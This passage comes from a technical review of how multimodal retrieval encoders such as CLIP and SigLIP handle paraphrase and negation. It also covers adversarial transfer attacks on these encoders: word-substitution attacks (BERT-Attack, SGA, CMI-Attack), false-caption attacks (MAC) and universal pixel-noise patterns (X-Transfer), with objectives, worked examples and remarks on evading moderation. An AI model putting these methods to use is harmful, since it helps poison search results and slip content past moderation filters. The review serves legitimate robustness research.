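| MMRet, based on CLIP (large) | 0.178 | 0.188 | 1.1 |
| MMRet, based on a multimodal language model | 0.224 | 0.162 | 0.7 |
| The same, with a reranker | 0.290 | 0.191 | 0.7 |

Mahadev and colleagues say that accurate models are three to five times as sensitive to wording as basic CLIP models, and suggest that the accurate models have overfitted to particular phrasings. That ratio holds only against the picture-only search. Compared with a CLIP search that also uses the instruction, the two MMRet models in the table are about 1.4 and 1.6 times as sensitive. Weak methods also look steady because a method that finds nothing under any wording has a gap of zero, whereas the better models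 vary less relative to their accuracy.

The picture-only result is also odd. That search doesn't use the instruction, so its gap should be exactly zero, but the reported gap is 0.037. Something other than wording must contribute to this gap, and may contribute to the others too.

### Are newer embedders steadier?

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *OmniRetriever*. Their encoder, OmniRetriever-7B, builds on a multimodal language model and handles text, video and sound. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to reword the captions of 3,782 video clips, changing at least 60% of the content words but keeping every object, action and sound. Recall@1 fell from 45.4% to 43.8% for retrieving clips from captions, and from 44.5% to 42.4% for retrieving captions from clips.

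A drop of about two points in recall isn't comparable to an instability of 0.568 or the loss of 36 images from the top 100, because a search can reorder most of its results and still keep the right clip in first place. Recall also doesn't show changes that cancel out. The first drop is a net loss of about 59 clips, but with the paraphrases the encoder could have lost 300 right answers and gained 241 others.

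The test was probably easier too. Its gallery was much smaller than Tran and Rossetto's million frames, and a language model drafted both the original captions and the paraphrases as fluent sentences, whereas people often type fragments with spelling mistakes. Liu and colleagues also tested only their own model on the paraphrases, so nobody knows how much CLIP or Gemini Embedding 2 would have lost on them.

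Comparisons within a single study provide better evidence. EVA02-L14, with its language model, was the most tolerant of paraphrases among Tran and Rossetto's seven models. In PinPoint, the version of MMRet based on a language model was more accurate than the large CLIP version and varied less. Newer designs are therefore probably steadier, but it is unclear by how much. Running CLIP on the OmniRetriever paraphrases would be an easy way to measure the difference.

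An average is also a poor guide to how a model performs against someone who can choose the wording. A user who wants to get past a filter on banned searches can try one paraphrase after another until the filter misses one. PinPoint's gap is the closest of these measures to that situation, because it compares the best of six wordings with the worst. For the MMRet model based on a language model, the average gap of 0.162 is nearly three-quarters of its average accuracy. A determined user could try far more than six paraphrases.

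### Word order and composition

A paraphrase should leave the results alone, but a change of word order can reverse the meaning. The benchmark Winoground tests this with sets of two pictures and two captions, where both captions use the same words in a different order. One picture might show a dog chasing a child, and the other a child chasing a dog. If $s(c, i)$ is the similarity of caption $c$ and image $i$, a model matches the captions correctly when

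$$s(c_1, i_1) > s(c_2, i_1) \quad \text{and} \quad s(c_2, i_2) > s(c_1, i_2)$$

Guessing satisfies both conditions 25% of the time. According to the research that Tran and Rossetto review, models like CLIP do only slightly better than chance on Winoground.

ARO, short for Attribution, Relation and Order, shows a model a picture with its true caption and a rearranged version of that caption. Yuksekgonul et al., who built ARO, concluded that models like CLIP often treat a caption as a bag of words, registering which words it contains but not how they fit together. They also made NegCLIP.

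A model can do well on a benchmark like this without using the image if the rearranged captions make no sense. For example, a language model can reject "the grass is eating the horse" from the text alone. To fix this, SugarCrepe, a later benchmark, replaces such captions with false ones that are fluent and plausible. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) calls the earlier kind of test "hackable".

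Tests of negation have had the same fault. In two of them, CREPE-Negate and CC-Neg, every caption with a negation is false, so a model can find the right answer by avoiding captions that contain "no" or "not". Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, point out that a model that never sees the picture beats vision-language models on both.

An encoder may therefore score well on these tests just by recognising odd sentences, which gives little protection against an attacker who writes fluent ones. This may be one reason why the false captions in MAC fooled NegCLIP about as often as CLIP, even though NegCLIP was trained on swapped captions.

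### Searches that say what to leave out

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduced NegBench, which has about 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical images. To build its retrieval test, the researchers chose an object that would fit each picture but was absent from it, and added a statement such as "There is no dog in the image" to the caption. A language model then reworded many of these captions.

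Adding a true statement that something is absent from the picture, such as a dog, lowered Recall@5 on COCO by 6.8 points for OpenAI's CLIP, and by 7.6 and 7.7 points for two versions trained on other data. The longer caption is still true of the picture, so the right image should rank at least as high as before. Mentioning an absent dog probably makes the model rank pictures of dogs higher.

The losses were larger on pairs of generated images, one with the object in question and one without it. Recall@5 fell by 23 points for NegCLIP and by 18 points for ConCLIP, a model trained specifically to handle negation.

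The other main part of NegBench asks a model to choose the true description of a picture from four options. Pokhrel and colleagues repeated this test on the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and sorted the results by the form of the right answer:

| Form of the right answer | COCO | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Says what is there | 69.1% | 82.6% |
| Says what is there and what isn't | 39.3% | 59.0% |
| Says only what isn't there | 6.8% | 3.3% |

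CLIP scores far below the 25% expected from guessing on the last row because the wrong options often name objects that are in the picture. If the encoder ignores "not", the caption "This image does not include a dog" matches a photograph of a dog more closely than "This image does not include a cat" does.

Alhamoud and colleagues found no improvement on these questions when they moved from the base version of CLIP to the huge one, or to the newer encoders SigLIP and AIMV2. Two medical encoders were 16 and 33 points less accurate at judging whether a condition was absent from an X-ray than at choosing which of two conditions it showed.

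This weakness could help an attacker who writes captions. A seller could truthfully describe a plastic bag as "not leather" and perhaps still have the listing appear in searches for leather bags. A caption that says an obvious object is absent may also rank above an accurate one. None of these studies tested such a listing in a working search engine. MAC's rules forbid easy negations because, given this weakness, they would otherwise make up many of the successful attacks.

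### Do the tests really measure negation?

NegBench's retrieval test accepts only the image each caption came from. COCO contains many similar scenes, so a search for a clean, empty kitchen with no person in sight has several correct results. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues argue in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) that this makes the recall figures unreliable.

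They replaced the labels with judgments from Qwen3-VL-32B, a multimodal language model. They used it to check first whether the retrieved picture fits the rest of the query and, if it does, whether the excluded object is present. The table shows their results for the first picture retrieved by each of four encoders of the same size. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Encoder | Labelled picture | Fits the rest of the query | Also leaves out the object | Share of fitting pictures that leave it out |
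|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24% | 47.2% | 40.3% | 85% |
| ConCLIP | 26% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 88% |
| NegCLIP | 37% | 62.0% | 53.1% | 86% |
| CLIP retrained on NegBench's data | 28% | 49.9% | 43.8% | 88% |

CLIP's first result was correct for 40% of the queries but counted as correct under the labels for only 24%, so the objection about missing labels is right. The encoders hardly differ in how they handle the negation, as the last column shows. NegCLIP leads because it is better at finding the right scene.

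The objection is weaker against the seven-point loss because the original captions have missing labels too, so the error affects recall both before and after the negation and may partly cancel out. Sammani and colleagues could have settled this by using the judge on the original captions, but they didn't.

An encoder that barely registers "no" could reach a rate of 85% by luck. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Know-Thy-Not* that in NegBench's COCO gallery, the excluded object rarely appears with the objects the user wants, so a search that ignores the negation can still do well. Their own benchmark, COCO-Confusion, puts pictures that contain both the wanted and the excluded objects into every gallery.

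At least one encoder from 2025 still has this problem. For the query "a car is present but no traffic light", the top five images SigLIP 2 retrieved all contained traffic lights.

### Training on negated captions

Encoders are trained on few useful negations. Park and colleagues found negation words in only 0.7% of the captions in LAION-400M, a dataset used to train several public versions of CLIP. Many of those words don't describe what is missing from the picture, such as the "NOT" in "You will NOT fail" from a caption for a rib recipe.

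To help CLIP handle negation, Alhamoud and colleagues retrained it on captions that mention objects missing from the image. A language model added these mentions to captions from CC12M, a set of about ten million images, and an object detector checked that the objects were absent. They also retrained CLIP on the original captions for comparison, and on a version of the data that included multiple-choice questions.

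| Extra training | Recall@5, ordinary captions | Recall@5, negated captions | Difference | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 6.8 | 39.2% |
| Original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 4.3 | 34.7% |
| Negated captions | 58.5% | 57.8% | 0.7 | 47.3% |
| Negated captions and multiple choice | 54.2% | 51.9% | 2.3 | 54.4% |

Training on negated captions raised recall on negated queries by almost ten points, but training on ordinary captions alone raised it by 6.5. The difference in recall between ordinary and negated queries is a better measure of the benefit, and that difference almost disappeared. The remaining weakness is clearer in the multiple-choice results, where the best version still got nearly half the answers wrong.

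Park and colleagues retrained only CLIP's text encoder, using 229,000 image-text pairs that included absent actions and attributes as well as absent objects. The ViT-B/32 version became more accurate at choosing whether a caption should say that an object is present or absent (80.2%, up from 71.0%) and at picking which of two image regions matches a negated description (64.1%, up from 57.7%, where guessing gives 50%).

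Training on negation can also improve recall without teaching an encoder much about absence. With just 20,000 training examples, *HANCLIP* (Le, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) raised CLIP ViT-B/32's Recall@5 on negated queries from 47.9% to 56.0%. On questions where the right answer describes only what is absent, accuracy rose from 6.9% to 10.9%, still far below chance. Many of the training sentences were double negatives, such as "It is not false that" followed by a true caption. An encoder can match these to the right picture by ignoring the negation.

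### Correcting a search without retraining

Sammani and colleagues suggest that CLIP's text encoder already detects negation, but that this has little effect on its output. They had a language model negate 4,000 captions, then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the original captions from the negated ones using the encoder's internal state at the final token. The classifier was at least 99% accurate at the fourth layer of all three CLIP models they tested.

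The classifier's weights define a direction in the encoder's internal space. To steer a negated query, they move the state $h$ at every layer towards the unit vector $w$ in that direction:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\, w$$

Steering worked best with $\alpha = 0.13$. On 900 short queries and a gallery of 25,000 pictures, it raised the share of correct first results from 44.9% to 54.3%, compared with 53.1% for CLIP retrained on NegBench's data. These figures come from the largest of three judges; with the two smaller ones, the retrained model scored slightly higher. Steering placed at least one correct picture in the top five for 98.0% of queries, against 88.0% for the retrained model, and it needed far less data than retraining.

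The classifier's accuracy shows that the encoder retains some information about the word "no", but not that it connects the word with the right object. Steering also did well on unusual scenes, such as a giraffe that isn't outdoors. It got eight right, compared with six for ordinary CLIP, but the test had only ten queries.

Kim and colleagues argue that correcting the query's embedding can only go so far. Suppose that two pictures both show a car and differ only in that one also has a traffic light. Let $\alpha_c$ be the strength of "traffic light" in the embedding of the second picture, and $\beta_c$ its strength in the embedding of the query "a car without a traffic light". In a simplified model where objects contribute separately, the first picture beats the second by

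$$s(i_{\text{without}}, q) - s(i_{\text{with}}, q) = -\alpha_c\,\beta_c$$

The search ranks them correctly only if $\beta_c$ is negative. But the correct pictures for this query contain no traffic lights, so rewarding the encoder for matching them does not push $\beta_c$ below zero. Removing the "traffic light" direction from the query sets $\beta_c$ to zero, which only produces a tie. The proof doesn't cover training on wrong pairs, which could in principle make $\beta_c$ negative. Kim and colleagues argue that in practice such training mostly teaches a general response to negation words, whatever the object.

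The Know-Thy-Not (KTN) method checks each picture for the object that the query excludes and subtracts a penalty from the picture's score. The table compares KTN with other remedies on ViT-B/32 versions of CLIP. The last column gives mean average precision on queries with one wanted and one excluded object.

| Method | NegBench, Recall@5 on negated queries | COCO-Confusion |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.9% | 63.2% |
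| NegCLIP | 65.2% | 64.4% |
| CLIP retrained on NegBench's data | 52.3% | 68.8% |
| NegationCLIP, from Park and colleagues | 62.0% | 72.9% |
| Removing the excluded object from the query's embedding | 58.3% | 73.2% |
| KTN | 62.0% | 82.8% |

The two tests rank the methods very differently. NegCLIP has the best recall on NegBench but barely improves on CLIP once the gallery contains pictures with both objects. The comparison isn't perfectly fair because the retrained models apparently started from a weaker version of CLIP than the one in the first row. Across nine encoders, including SigLIP 2, KTN raised the COCO-Confusion score by up to 25.6 points.

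Other methods, including *SpaceVLM* (2025), also split the query into what the user wants and what they don't. Pokhrel and colleagues turn "a kitchen with no toaster" into a search for "a kitchen" and lower the score of pictures that resemble "a photo of a toaster". On NegBench's multiple-choice questions for COCO, this raised the accuracy of a LAION-trained CLIP from 24.8% to 82.4%. That figure depends on comparing the objects named in the four answer options, and an ordinary search has no such options. Without that comparison, the method still improved retrieval, including with SigLIP 2.

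Checking for an object works only when the query excludes that object. A picture with a bowl may be a correct result for "a fruit not in a bowl", so the search has to determine where the fruit is.

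## Experiments that carry an attack from one encoder to another

An attacker who can't get a search engine's encoder can build an attack on a public one and hope it also works on the search engine's. In published experiments that transfer attacks between two versions of CLIP, changing one word in a caption succeeds in 27% to 37% of cases, while adding faint noise to the picture succeeds in 1% to 8%. But many of these word changes probably make the caption false, and a false caption should match the picture less well on any encoder. Noise also transfers much better when the attacker allows larger pixel changes and builds it on many encoders at once.

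### Changing one word with BERT-Attack

Most of these experiments change captions with BERT-Attack, limited to one changed word and ten candidate replacements, as in Zhang and colleagues' 2022 attack on CLIP and ALBEF.

Take the caption "A man in a red jacket rides a horse along a beach". The attack has four steps:

1. Hide each word in turn and measure how far the caption's embedding moves. Suppose the embedding without "red" has a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the original, the one without "beach" 0.92, and the one without "horse" 0.85. "Horse" has the most influence, so the attacker replaces that word.
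2. Ask the language model BERT for ten words that fit in the gap.
3. Put each candidate into the caption and embed the result.
4. Keep the version that does the most damage.

RoCOCO uses the same measurement but replaces the word with the least influence, because it aims to produce a false caption that the encoder can't distinguish from the true one.

Studies define damage in different ways. Zhang and colleagues keep the caption whose embedding is furthest from the original caption's. Lu and colleagues, in their Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA), keep the caption that matches the image least. With invented scores for four of the ten candidates, their choice might look like this:

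| Word in place of "horse" | Similarity to the image |
|---|---|
| horse (original) | 0.31 |
| pony | 0.29 |
| camel | 0.25 |
| bike | 0.21 |
| wave | 0.19 |

The attacker picks "wave". Only "pony" leaves the caption roughly true, and it barely lowers the score.

### Changing the caption and the image together

Changing both the caption and the image should do more damage than changing either alone, but two separately built changes can work against each other. The noise might move the image's embedding in the same direction as the new word moved the caption's, leaving the two about as close as before. Zhang and colleagues designed Co-Attack to prevent this. It changes the caption first, because words allow only a limited set of choices, and then fits the noise to the new caption. For a dual encoder such as CLIP, the noise solves

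$$\max_{x'}\; D\big(f(x'),\, f(x)\big) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x'),\, g(t')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_p |x'_p - x_p| \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the noisy one, $t'$ the altered caption, and $f$ and $g$ the image and text encoders. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how different two vectors are after conversion to probabilities. The attack moves the noisy image's embedding away from both the original image's embedding and the altered caption's, and $\alpha = 3$ sets the balance between the two. The pixel budget $\epsilon$ is 2/255.

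When the attacker had full access to the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, coordinating the word change with the noise, as Co-Attack does, worked better than building the two separately. In image-to-text search on Flickr30K, the reported success rate was 19.6% for the word change alone, 56.2% for noise alone, 64.0% for the two built separately and 73.8% for Co-Attack.

These percentages aren't comparable with those in later papers. For text-to-image search on COCO, Zhang and colleagues report a 32.31% success rate for Co-Attack on this version of CLIP, while Lu and colleagues report 98.80% for the same attack. Zhang and colleagues probably measured the drop in Recall@1 in percentage points, and Lu and colleagues probably measured the share of initially correct results that became wrong. The two figures would then agree if CLIP ranked the right image first for about a third of the captions before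 the attack, which is a realistic score for that model.

Lu and colleagues found that Co-Attack often failed on other encoders because each image has several captions. Noise built on ALBEF might move an image away from the caption used in the attack, but on another encoder the image could still match one of its other four captions. Of the images that no longer matched any of their captions on ALBEF, about half matched one of the other captions again on TCL, which has the same architecture as ALBEF but different training objectives.

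SGA therefore uses all of an image's captions, $t_1, \dots, t_M$, and several sizes of the image. It has three steps:

$$t'_i = \arg\min_{t'_i}\; \cos\big(f(x),\, g(t'_i)\big) \quad \text{for each caption } i$$

$$x' = \arg\min_{x'}\; \sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{s}\cos\big(f(\mathrm{resize}(x', s)),\, g(t'_i)\big)$$

$$t' = \arg\min_{t'}\; \cos\big(f(x'),\, g(t')\big)$$

Each new caption may differ from its original by one word, and the image stays within 2/255 of the original. The scale $s$ takes five values, from half the original size to one and a half times that size.

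In the beach example, the first step turns "horse" into "wave" and changes one word in each of the photograph's other captions. The second step adds noise that moves the photograph away from all the altered captions. These captions still mention the man, the jacket and the beach, so the noise weakens those matches too. The third step tries the ten words again, this time against the noisy photograph. If "bike" now scores 0.03 and "wave" 0.05, the final caption says "bike".

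The order of the steps had little effect on attacks built on ALBEF and tested on TCL. Starting with the image and changing it again at the end raised the success rate from 45.4% to 45.8%. Using several image sizes and captions made a larger difference. The success rate fell from 45.9% to 34.0% with a single image size, and to 40.0% with a single caption.

SGA tripled Co-Attack's success rate between these two models, from 15.2% to 45.4% in image-to-text search. From ALBEF to the ViT version of CLIP, the rate rose only from 23.6% to 33.4%. BERT-Attack, which changes only the text, reached 29.3% on that pair, so most of SGA's success there probably came from the changed words.

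### How words and noise compare

In their appendix, Lu and colleagues report separate results for word changes, made with BERT-Attack, and noise, made with projected gradient descent at 2/255. One of their CLIP models encodes images with ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides a picture into patches, and the other uses ResNet-101, a convolutional network that scans the picture with small filters. The table shows how often each attack pushed a correct answer out of first place on Flickr30K.

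| Built on | Tested on | Word, image-to-text | Word, text-to-image | Noise, image-to-text | Noise, text-to-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ViT | 28.34% | 39.08% | 70.92% | 78.61% |
| ViT | ResNet | 30.40% | 37.43% | 5.36% | 8.44% |
| ResNet | ResNet | 30.40% | 40.10% | 86.46% | 92.25% |
| ResNet | ViT | 27.12% | 37.44% | 1.10% | 6.60% |

Pixel noise does far more damage than a changed word on the encoder it was built for, but almost none on the other encoder. A changed word works about equally well on both. On COCO, where the larger gallery makes the top result easier to displace, transferred word changes succeeded in 45% to 57% of cases and transferred noise in 5% to 11%.

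Changing a word usually moves the right answer down only a few places. When Lu and colleagues applied edits made against ViT to ResNet on Flickr30K, all the right captions dropped out of the top ten for 6% of images, and the right image dropped out for 19% of captions. A shopper scrolling through a page of results would often still find the item.

The two CLIP models have different image encoders but text encoders of the same design, which may have put noise at a disadvantage in the comparison. However, word changes also transferred between models with quite different text encoders. The next table gives the success rate of word changes alone in text-to-image search.

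| Built on | Tested on ALBEF | Tested on TCL | Tested on CLIP ViT | Tested on CLIP ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 27.46% | 28.07% | 43.17% | 46.11% |
| TCL | 26.82% | 29.17% | 44.49% | 46.07% |
| CLIP ViT | 22.64% | 25.07% | 39.08% | 37.43% |
| CLIP ResNet | 23.27% | 25.48% | 37.44% | 40.10% |

The success rate depends mainly on the target model. Changing the model used to choose the word shifts the rate on any one target by at most nine points. With noise, however, the rates on CLIP ViT range from 7% to 79%.

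Words chosen with ALBEF did more damage to CLIP than to ALBEF. If the search had found weaknesses specific to ALBEF, it should have worked best on ALBEF. But the correct result may drop from first place more easily with CLIP, because CLIP is less accurate on this dataset and has no joint network to reorder the top candidates.

### When noise transfers better than words

SGA's adversarial noise transfers between encoders better than the ordinary kind. Lu and colleagues also tested the two halves of SGA separately. The table gives each half's success rate in image-to-text search, followed by its rate in text-to-image search.

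| Built on | Tested on | SGA's word changes | SGA's noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | TCL | 12.6%, 26.4% | 21.2%, 28.0% |
| TCL | ALBEF | 10.8%, 24.8% | 27.1%, 34.5% |
| ALBEF | CLIP ViT | 27.2%, 36.8% | 10.9%, 16.7% |
| CLIP ViT | ALBEF | 8.1%, 19.5% | 3.9%, 7.7% |
| CLIP ViT | CLIP ResNet | 29.9%, 36.4% | 11.2%, 15.7% |
| CLIP ResNet | CLIP ViT | 26.5%, 37.7% | 3.2%, 9.3% |

Noise transferred better than words in both directions between ALBEF and TCL, which share an architecture, but words transferred better between less similar models. An attacker who knows the target's architecture might therefore prefer noise even at this small budget.

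Some of the figures for noise attacks transferred between ALBEF and CLIP may be slightly misleading. ALBEF takes larger images than CLIP, so the researchers resized each noisy image before testing it on the other model. Resizing can remove noise, but it can also cause a few errors by itself. Testing resized images without noise would show how many errors resizing causes.

### Which replacement words transfer best

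Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision-Language Pre-training Models through Collaborative Multimodal Interaction*, introduced CMI-Attack, a successor to SGA that takes its replacement words from a different source. It uses GloVe, a public table of word vectors learned from which words appear near each other in text. For a word $w$, the candidates are all the words $w'$ that satisfy

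$$\mathrm{sim}(w', w) > \tau$$

where sim is the similarity of the two GloVe vectors and $\tau$ is a threshold. If the table doesn't contain the word, the attacker asks a gap-filling language model for candidates, much as in BERT-Attack. In either case, the attacker then keeps the candidate that moves the caption furthest from the image.

The attack also records the image gradients while it searches for a word and uses them as a starting point for the noise. This helps much less than the GloVe word list. With ALBEF as the surrogate and the ViT version of CLIP as the target, the GloVe words raised average success over the two retrieval directions from 42.0% to 47.3%, and adding the recorded gradients raised it to 48.0%.

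Fu and colleagues then compared several sources of replacement words. They built each attack on ALBEF and changed both the image and the caption. The table shows each attack's success in image-to-text search, then in text-to-image search.

| Source of replacement words | Tested on TCL | Tested on CLIP ViT | Tested on CLIP ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet synonyms | 30.7%, 37.0% | 12.4%, 18.8% | 13.7%, 19.3% |
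| Gap-filling language model | 48.7%, 59.5% | 36.6%, 48.5% | 40.2%, 50.7% |
| GloVe neighbours | 61.8%, 69.4% | 41.1%, 53.7% | 46.1%, 54.3% |

They conclude that words chosen through embeddings transfer better because the attack takes account of the space that images and texts share. That explanation is doubtful, because GloVe's vectors are learned from text alone and have no connection to CLIP's or ALBEF's shared space.

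A simpler explanation is that the lists differ in how often their substitutions change a caption's meaning. WordNet's synonyms are supposed to mean the same thing. A gap-filling model returns any word that fits the sentence. GloVe's nearest neighbours include many words that appear in similar contexts but mean something else, such as "red" and "blue" or "man" and "woman". Replacing one with the other usually makes a caption false.

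The synonym results fit this explanation well. SGA's noise alone, computed on ALBEF, reached 10.9% and 16.7% on the ViT version of CLIP. Noise and WordNet synonyms together reached 12.4% and 18.8%, so the synonyms added about two points. This comparison is rough because the two studies computed the noise differently. WordNet also lists few synonyms for many common nouns, so the attacker may have had fewer words to choose from. A fair test would give each method the same number of candidates.

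### Does a transferred word change reveal a shared weakness?

If noise added to a picture transfers to the target encoder, that is clear evidence of a fault in the encoder, because the picture still shows the same thing. An attack that changes a word in the caption may transfer even when the encoder is working correctly. If the caption now says that the man rides a bike instead of a horse, even a perfect encoder should give it a lower score for the photograph of the horse, and might rank a picture of a cyclist first.

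Such correct behaviour could account for much of the transfer. Suppose that 60% of the changes make the caption false, and that a perfect encoder would fail to retrieve the original image for half of those captions. The attack would then succeed 30% of the time on a perfect encoder, which is close to the rates between the two CLIP models. The 60% and the half are guesses, since Lu and colleagues and Fu and colleagues don't report how many of their altered captions were still true of the picture.

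Several results suggest that the share of false captions is high. BERT-Attack picks the word that matters most to the caption's embedding, then the replacement that does the most damage. Its success hardly depends on which model is used to choose the word. Words with similar uses but different meanings transfer best, while synonyms transfer poorly. Human judges of altered reviews found that BERT-Attack often changes a text's sentiment (discussed under measures of success). Ahn and colleagues criticise earlier attacks, including SGA, for producing paraphrases or unnatural sentences without checking whether the original caption entails the new one.

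Some transferred word changes may still be real successes. Some gap-filling replacements do keep a caption true, and Tran and Rossetto's tests show that ordinary paraphrases can disturb CLIP's rankings a lot. To separate real successes from false ones, researchers could show people each altered caption with its photograph, keep only the captions that are still true, and recalculate the transfer rates. They should also replace the same words with random choices from the same list, to measure how much damage a change does without any search.

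### False captions tried on several encoders

MAC avoids this problem because its captions are meant to be false, and an attack succeeds only if the encoder scores the false caption above the true one. A perfect encoder would therefore have an attack success rate of zero. Changing "horse" to "bike" is a success under SGA if the photograph drops from first place, but under MAC it is a success only if the encoder scores the "bike" caption above the "horse" caption.

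Ahn and colleagues trained their caption writer against one encoder, used it to choose among four captions per image, and then tested the chosen captions on other encoders. The table shows the results for captions selected on CLIP ViT-H/14.

| Tested on | Untrained writer | Retrained writer |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19.19% | 42.10% |
| SigLIP | 13.24% | 29.37% |
| NegCLIP | 12.72% | 25.40% |
| BLIP | 9.24% | 19.84% |

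The untrained writer's captions succeeded on CLIP in 6.88% of cases when it made a single attempt with no selection. Ahn and colleagues don't give this baseline for the other encoders. The best substitute is the middle column, which still benefits from selection on CLIP.

Selecting captions that succeed on CLIP raises the success rate on other encoders even if the encoders share no weaknesses, because three of MAC's four conditions involve only the text. The selected captions have already met those three and need to meet only the fourth on SigLIP.

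The video results allow a rough estimate of this head start. With a single attempt, 40.8% of the captions passed the entailment check, 74.9% the limit on rewording and 98.1% the rules, while 7.7% passed all three and the comparison of scores. If the three text checks are independent, about 30% of the captions passed all of them, and around a quarter of those valid captions (7.7 out of 30) fooled the video encoder without any selection. Success rates of 20% to 29% on a new image encoder may therefore require little more than a supply of valid false captions. However, the checks probably aren't independent, and the video encoder may be easier to fool than the image encoder.

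A better test is whether it matters which encoder selected the captions. The full table, with the retrained writer, allows this comparison:

| Selected on | Tested on CLIP | Tested on SigLIP | Tested on NegCLIP | Tested on BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 42.10% | 29.37% | 25.40% | 19.84% |
| SigLIP | 28.63% | 41.04% | 23.63% | 19.11% |
| NegCLIP | 24.84% | 23.84% | 40.81% | 18.02% |
| BLIP | 25.25% | 25.01% | 23.77% | 32.50% |

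Selecting captions on the target encoder itself adds at least 11 points, so each encoder has some weaknesses that the others don't share. Captions selected on SigLIP fool CLIP slightly more often than captions selected on NegCLIP or BLIP do, and captions selected on CLIP have the same advantage on SigLIP. This difference of about three to six points suggests that CLIP and SigLIP share a few particular errors. Captions selected on any of the other three encoders fool BLIP at almost the same rate. The table clearly shows that all four encoders make this kind of mistake, but it is weaker evidence that they make it on the same captions. Counting the individual captions that fooled two encoders at once would show whether they do.

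The distinction matters less to an attacker. One who can select captions only with CLIP achieves 61% to 72% of the success rate they would have with direct access to SigLIP, NegCLIP or BLIP. The share was almost the same before retraining, at 61% to 67%. Retraining roughly doubled the success rate on every encoder, but it didn't make the captions noticeably more specific to CLIP.

MAC has a smaller version of the original problem, because its entailment check doesn't use the picture and can accept captions that are true of it. Those captions would transfer especially well, because every good encoder would score them as matching the picture.

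### One pattern of noise for every image

The poor transfer of noise in the SGA experiments depends partly on the small budget and the single surrogate. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, used a budget of 12/255, six times as large, and up to 64 surrogates. They also looked for one pattern of noise that would work on any image. If $\delta$ is the noise and $f_1, \dots, f_k$ are the image encoders in use, the search solves

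$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x)\big)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_p|\delta_p| \le \epsilon$$

$\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over many images. The noise moves each image away from its original embedding, so the attacker doesn't need captions or text encoders.

Running 64 encoders at every step would be slow, so the program uses only a few at a time. It scores each encoder by

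$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

and picks the highest scores. $R_i$ is a running average of how similar the noisy and clean embeddings still are, so it is high for encoders that have resisted the noise. $n_i$ is the number of times the program has used encoder $i$, and $n$ is the total for all encoders. Suppose that $n$ is 400. An encoder with $R_i = 0.7$ and 50 uses scores about 1.19, while one with $R_i = 0.4$ and only 5 uses scores about 1.95. The program picks the second because it knows less about it.

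The researchers tested the pattern on nine CLIP-style encoders outside the pool, including SigLIP, a very large MetaCLIP model and five encoders from OpenAI. They added the pattern to every image in COCO and measured the drop rate in Recall@1.

| Encoders in the pool | Drop rate, image-to-text | Drop rate, text-to-image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.3% | 34.5% |
| 16 | 63.7% | 58.8% |
| 32 | 70.1% | 65.7% |
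| 64 | 71.8% | 65.8% |

The best of six earlier methods for making universal noise reached 43.8% and 35.7%. Most of the gain came from the first 16 encoders, and increasing the number from 32 to 64 made almost no difference in text-to-image search.

The variety of encoders in the pool mattered more than the scoring rule. On a set of classification tasks with the 16-encoder pool, picking encoders at random gave an average success rate of 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the scoring rule. Using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8.

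These results show that word changes do not always transfer better than noise. On COCO, the transferred word changes in Lu and colleagues' experiments succeeded in 45% to 57% of cases, compared with 66% to 72% for noise made with X-Transfer's largest surrogate pool. With a single surrogate, X-Transfer's noise did worse than the word changes. The studies used different target encoders and slightly different measures, and noise at 12/255 is much easier to see than noise at 2/255, so the comparison is weak evidence of which attack is stronger under equal conditions. It shows that an attacker can overcome poor transfer with a larger noise budget and more surrogates.

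A universal pattern is also convenient because the attacker computes it once and can add it to any number of pictures. Huang and colleagues have published a collection of such patterns, so a seller who wants to hide a listing from moderators could download one and use it without running an encoder.

The test alters every image in the gallery, whereas an outsider can change only their own. When every image carries the same pattern, some of its effect may cancel out in text-to-image search, because the pattern also affects the competing images. A single altered image among clean ones would probably fall further in the ranking.

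Many of the patterns resemble buildings mixed with scraps of nonsense text, although the encoders associate them with unrelated things such as cheese. Encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures produced patterns that look like aerial pictures. The usual distinction between faint noise and recognisable content is therefore less clear at this larger budget.

### Transfer to the encoders of 2025 and 2026

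These transfer experiments all used older encoders. SGA and CMI-Attack used ALBEF, TCL and two CLIP models from 2021 and 2022. The newest encoder in MAC's table is SigLIP, from 2023, and X-Transfer's nine targets were all CLIP models or close relatives. None of these studies tested an embedder built on a multimodal language model, such as Qwen3-VL-Embedding, or a commercial one such as Gemini Embedding 2.

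The nearest evidence comes from document retrieval experiments on ColPali and GME, where noise built on other encoders never brought a poisoned page to the top. X-Transfer might still work on these models because it only has to move an image's embedding away from its original position, which is easier than moving a page's embedding close to particular queries, as that attack had to do. Other recent transfer results are modest, and the attack in *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) usually failed to keep the right captions out of the top ten.

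False captions could transfer differently to the Qwen and Gemini models, which were trained with hard negatives. NegCLIP was also trained with hard negatives, yet a quarter of the captions selected on CLIP still fooled it. Testing the newer models would be simple because X-Transfer's patterns are public and anyone can run MAC's captions through an encoder with public weights.

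## Experiments that place misleading words inside images

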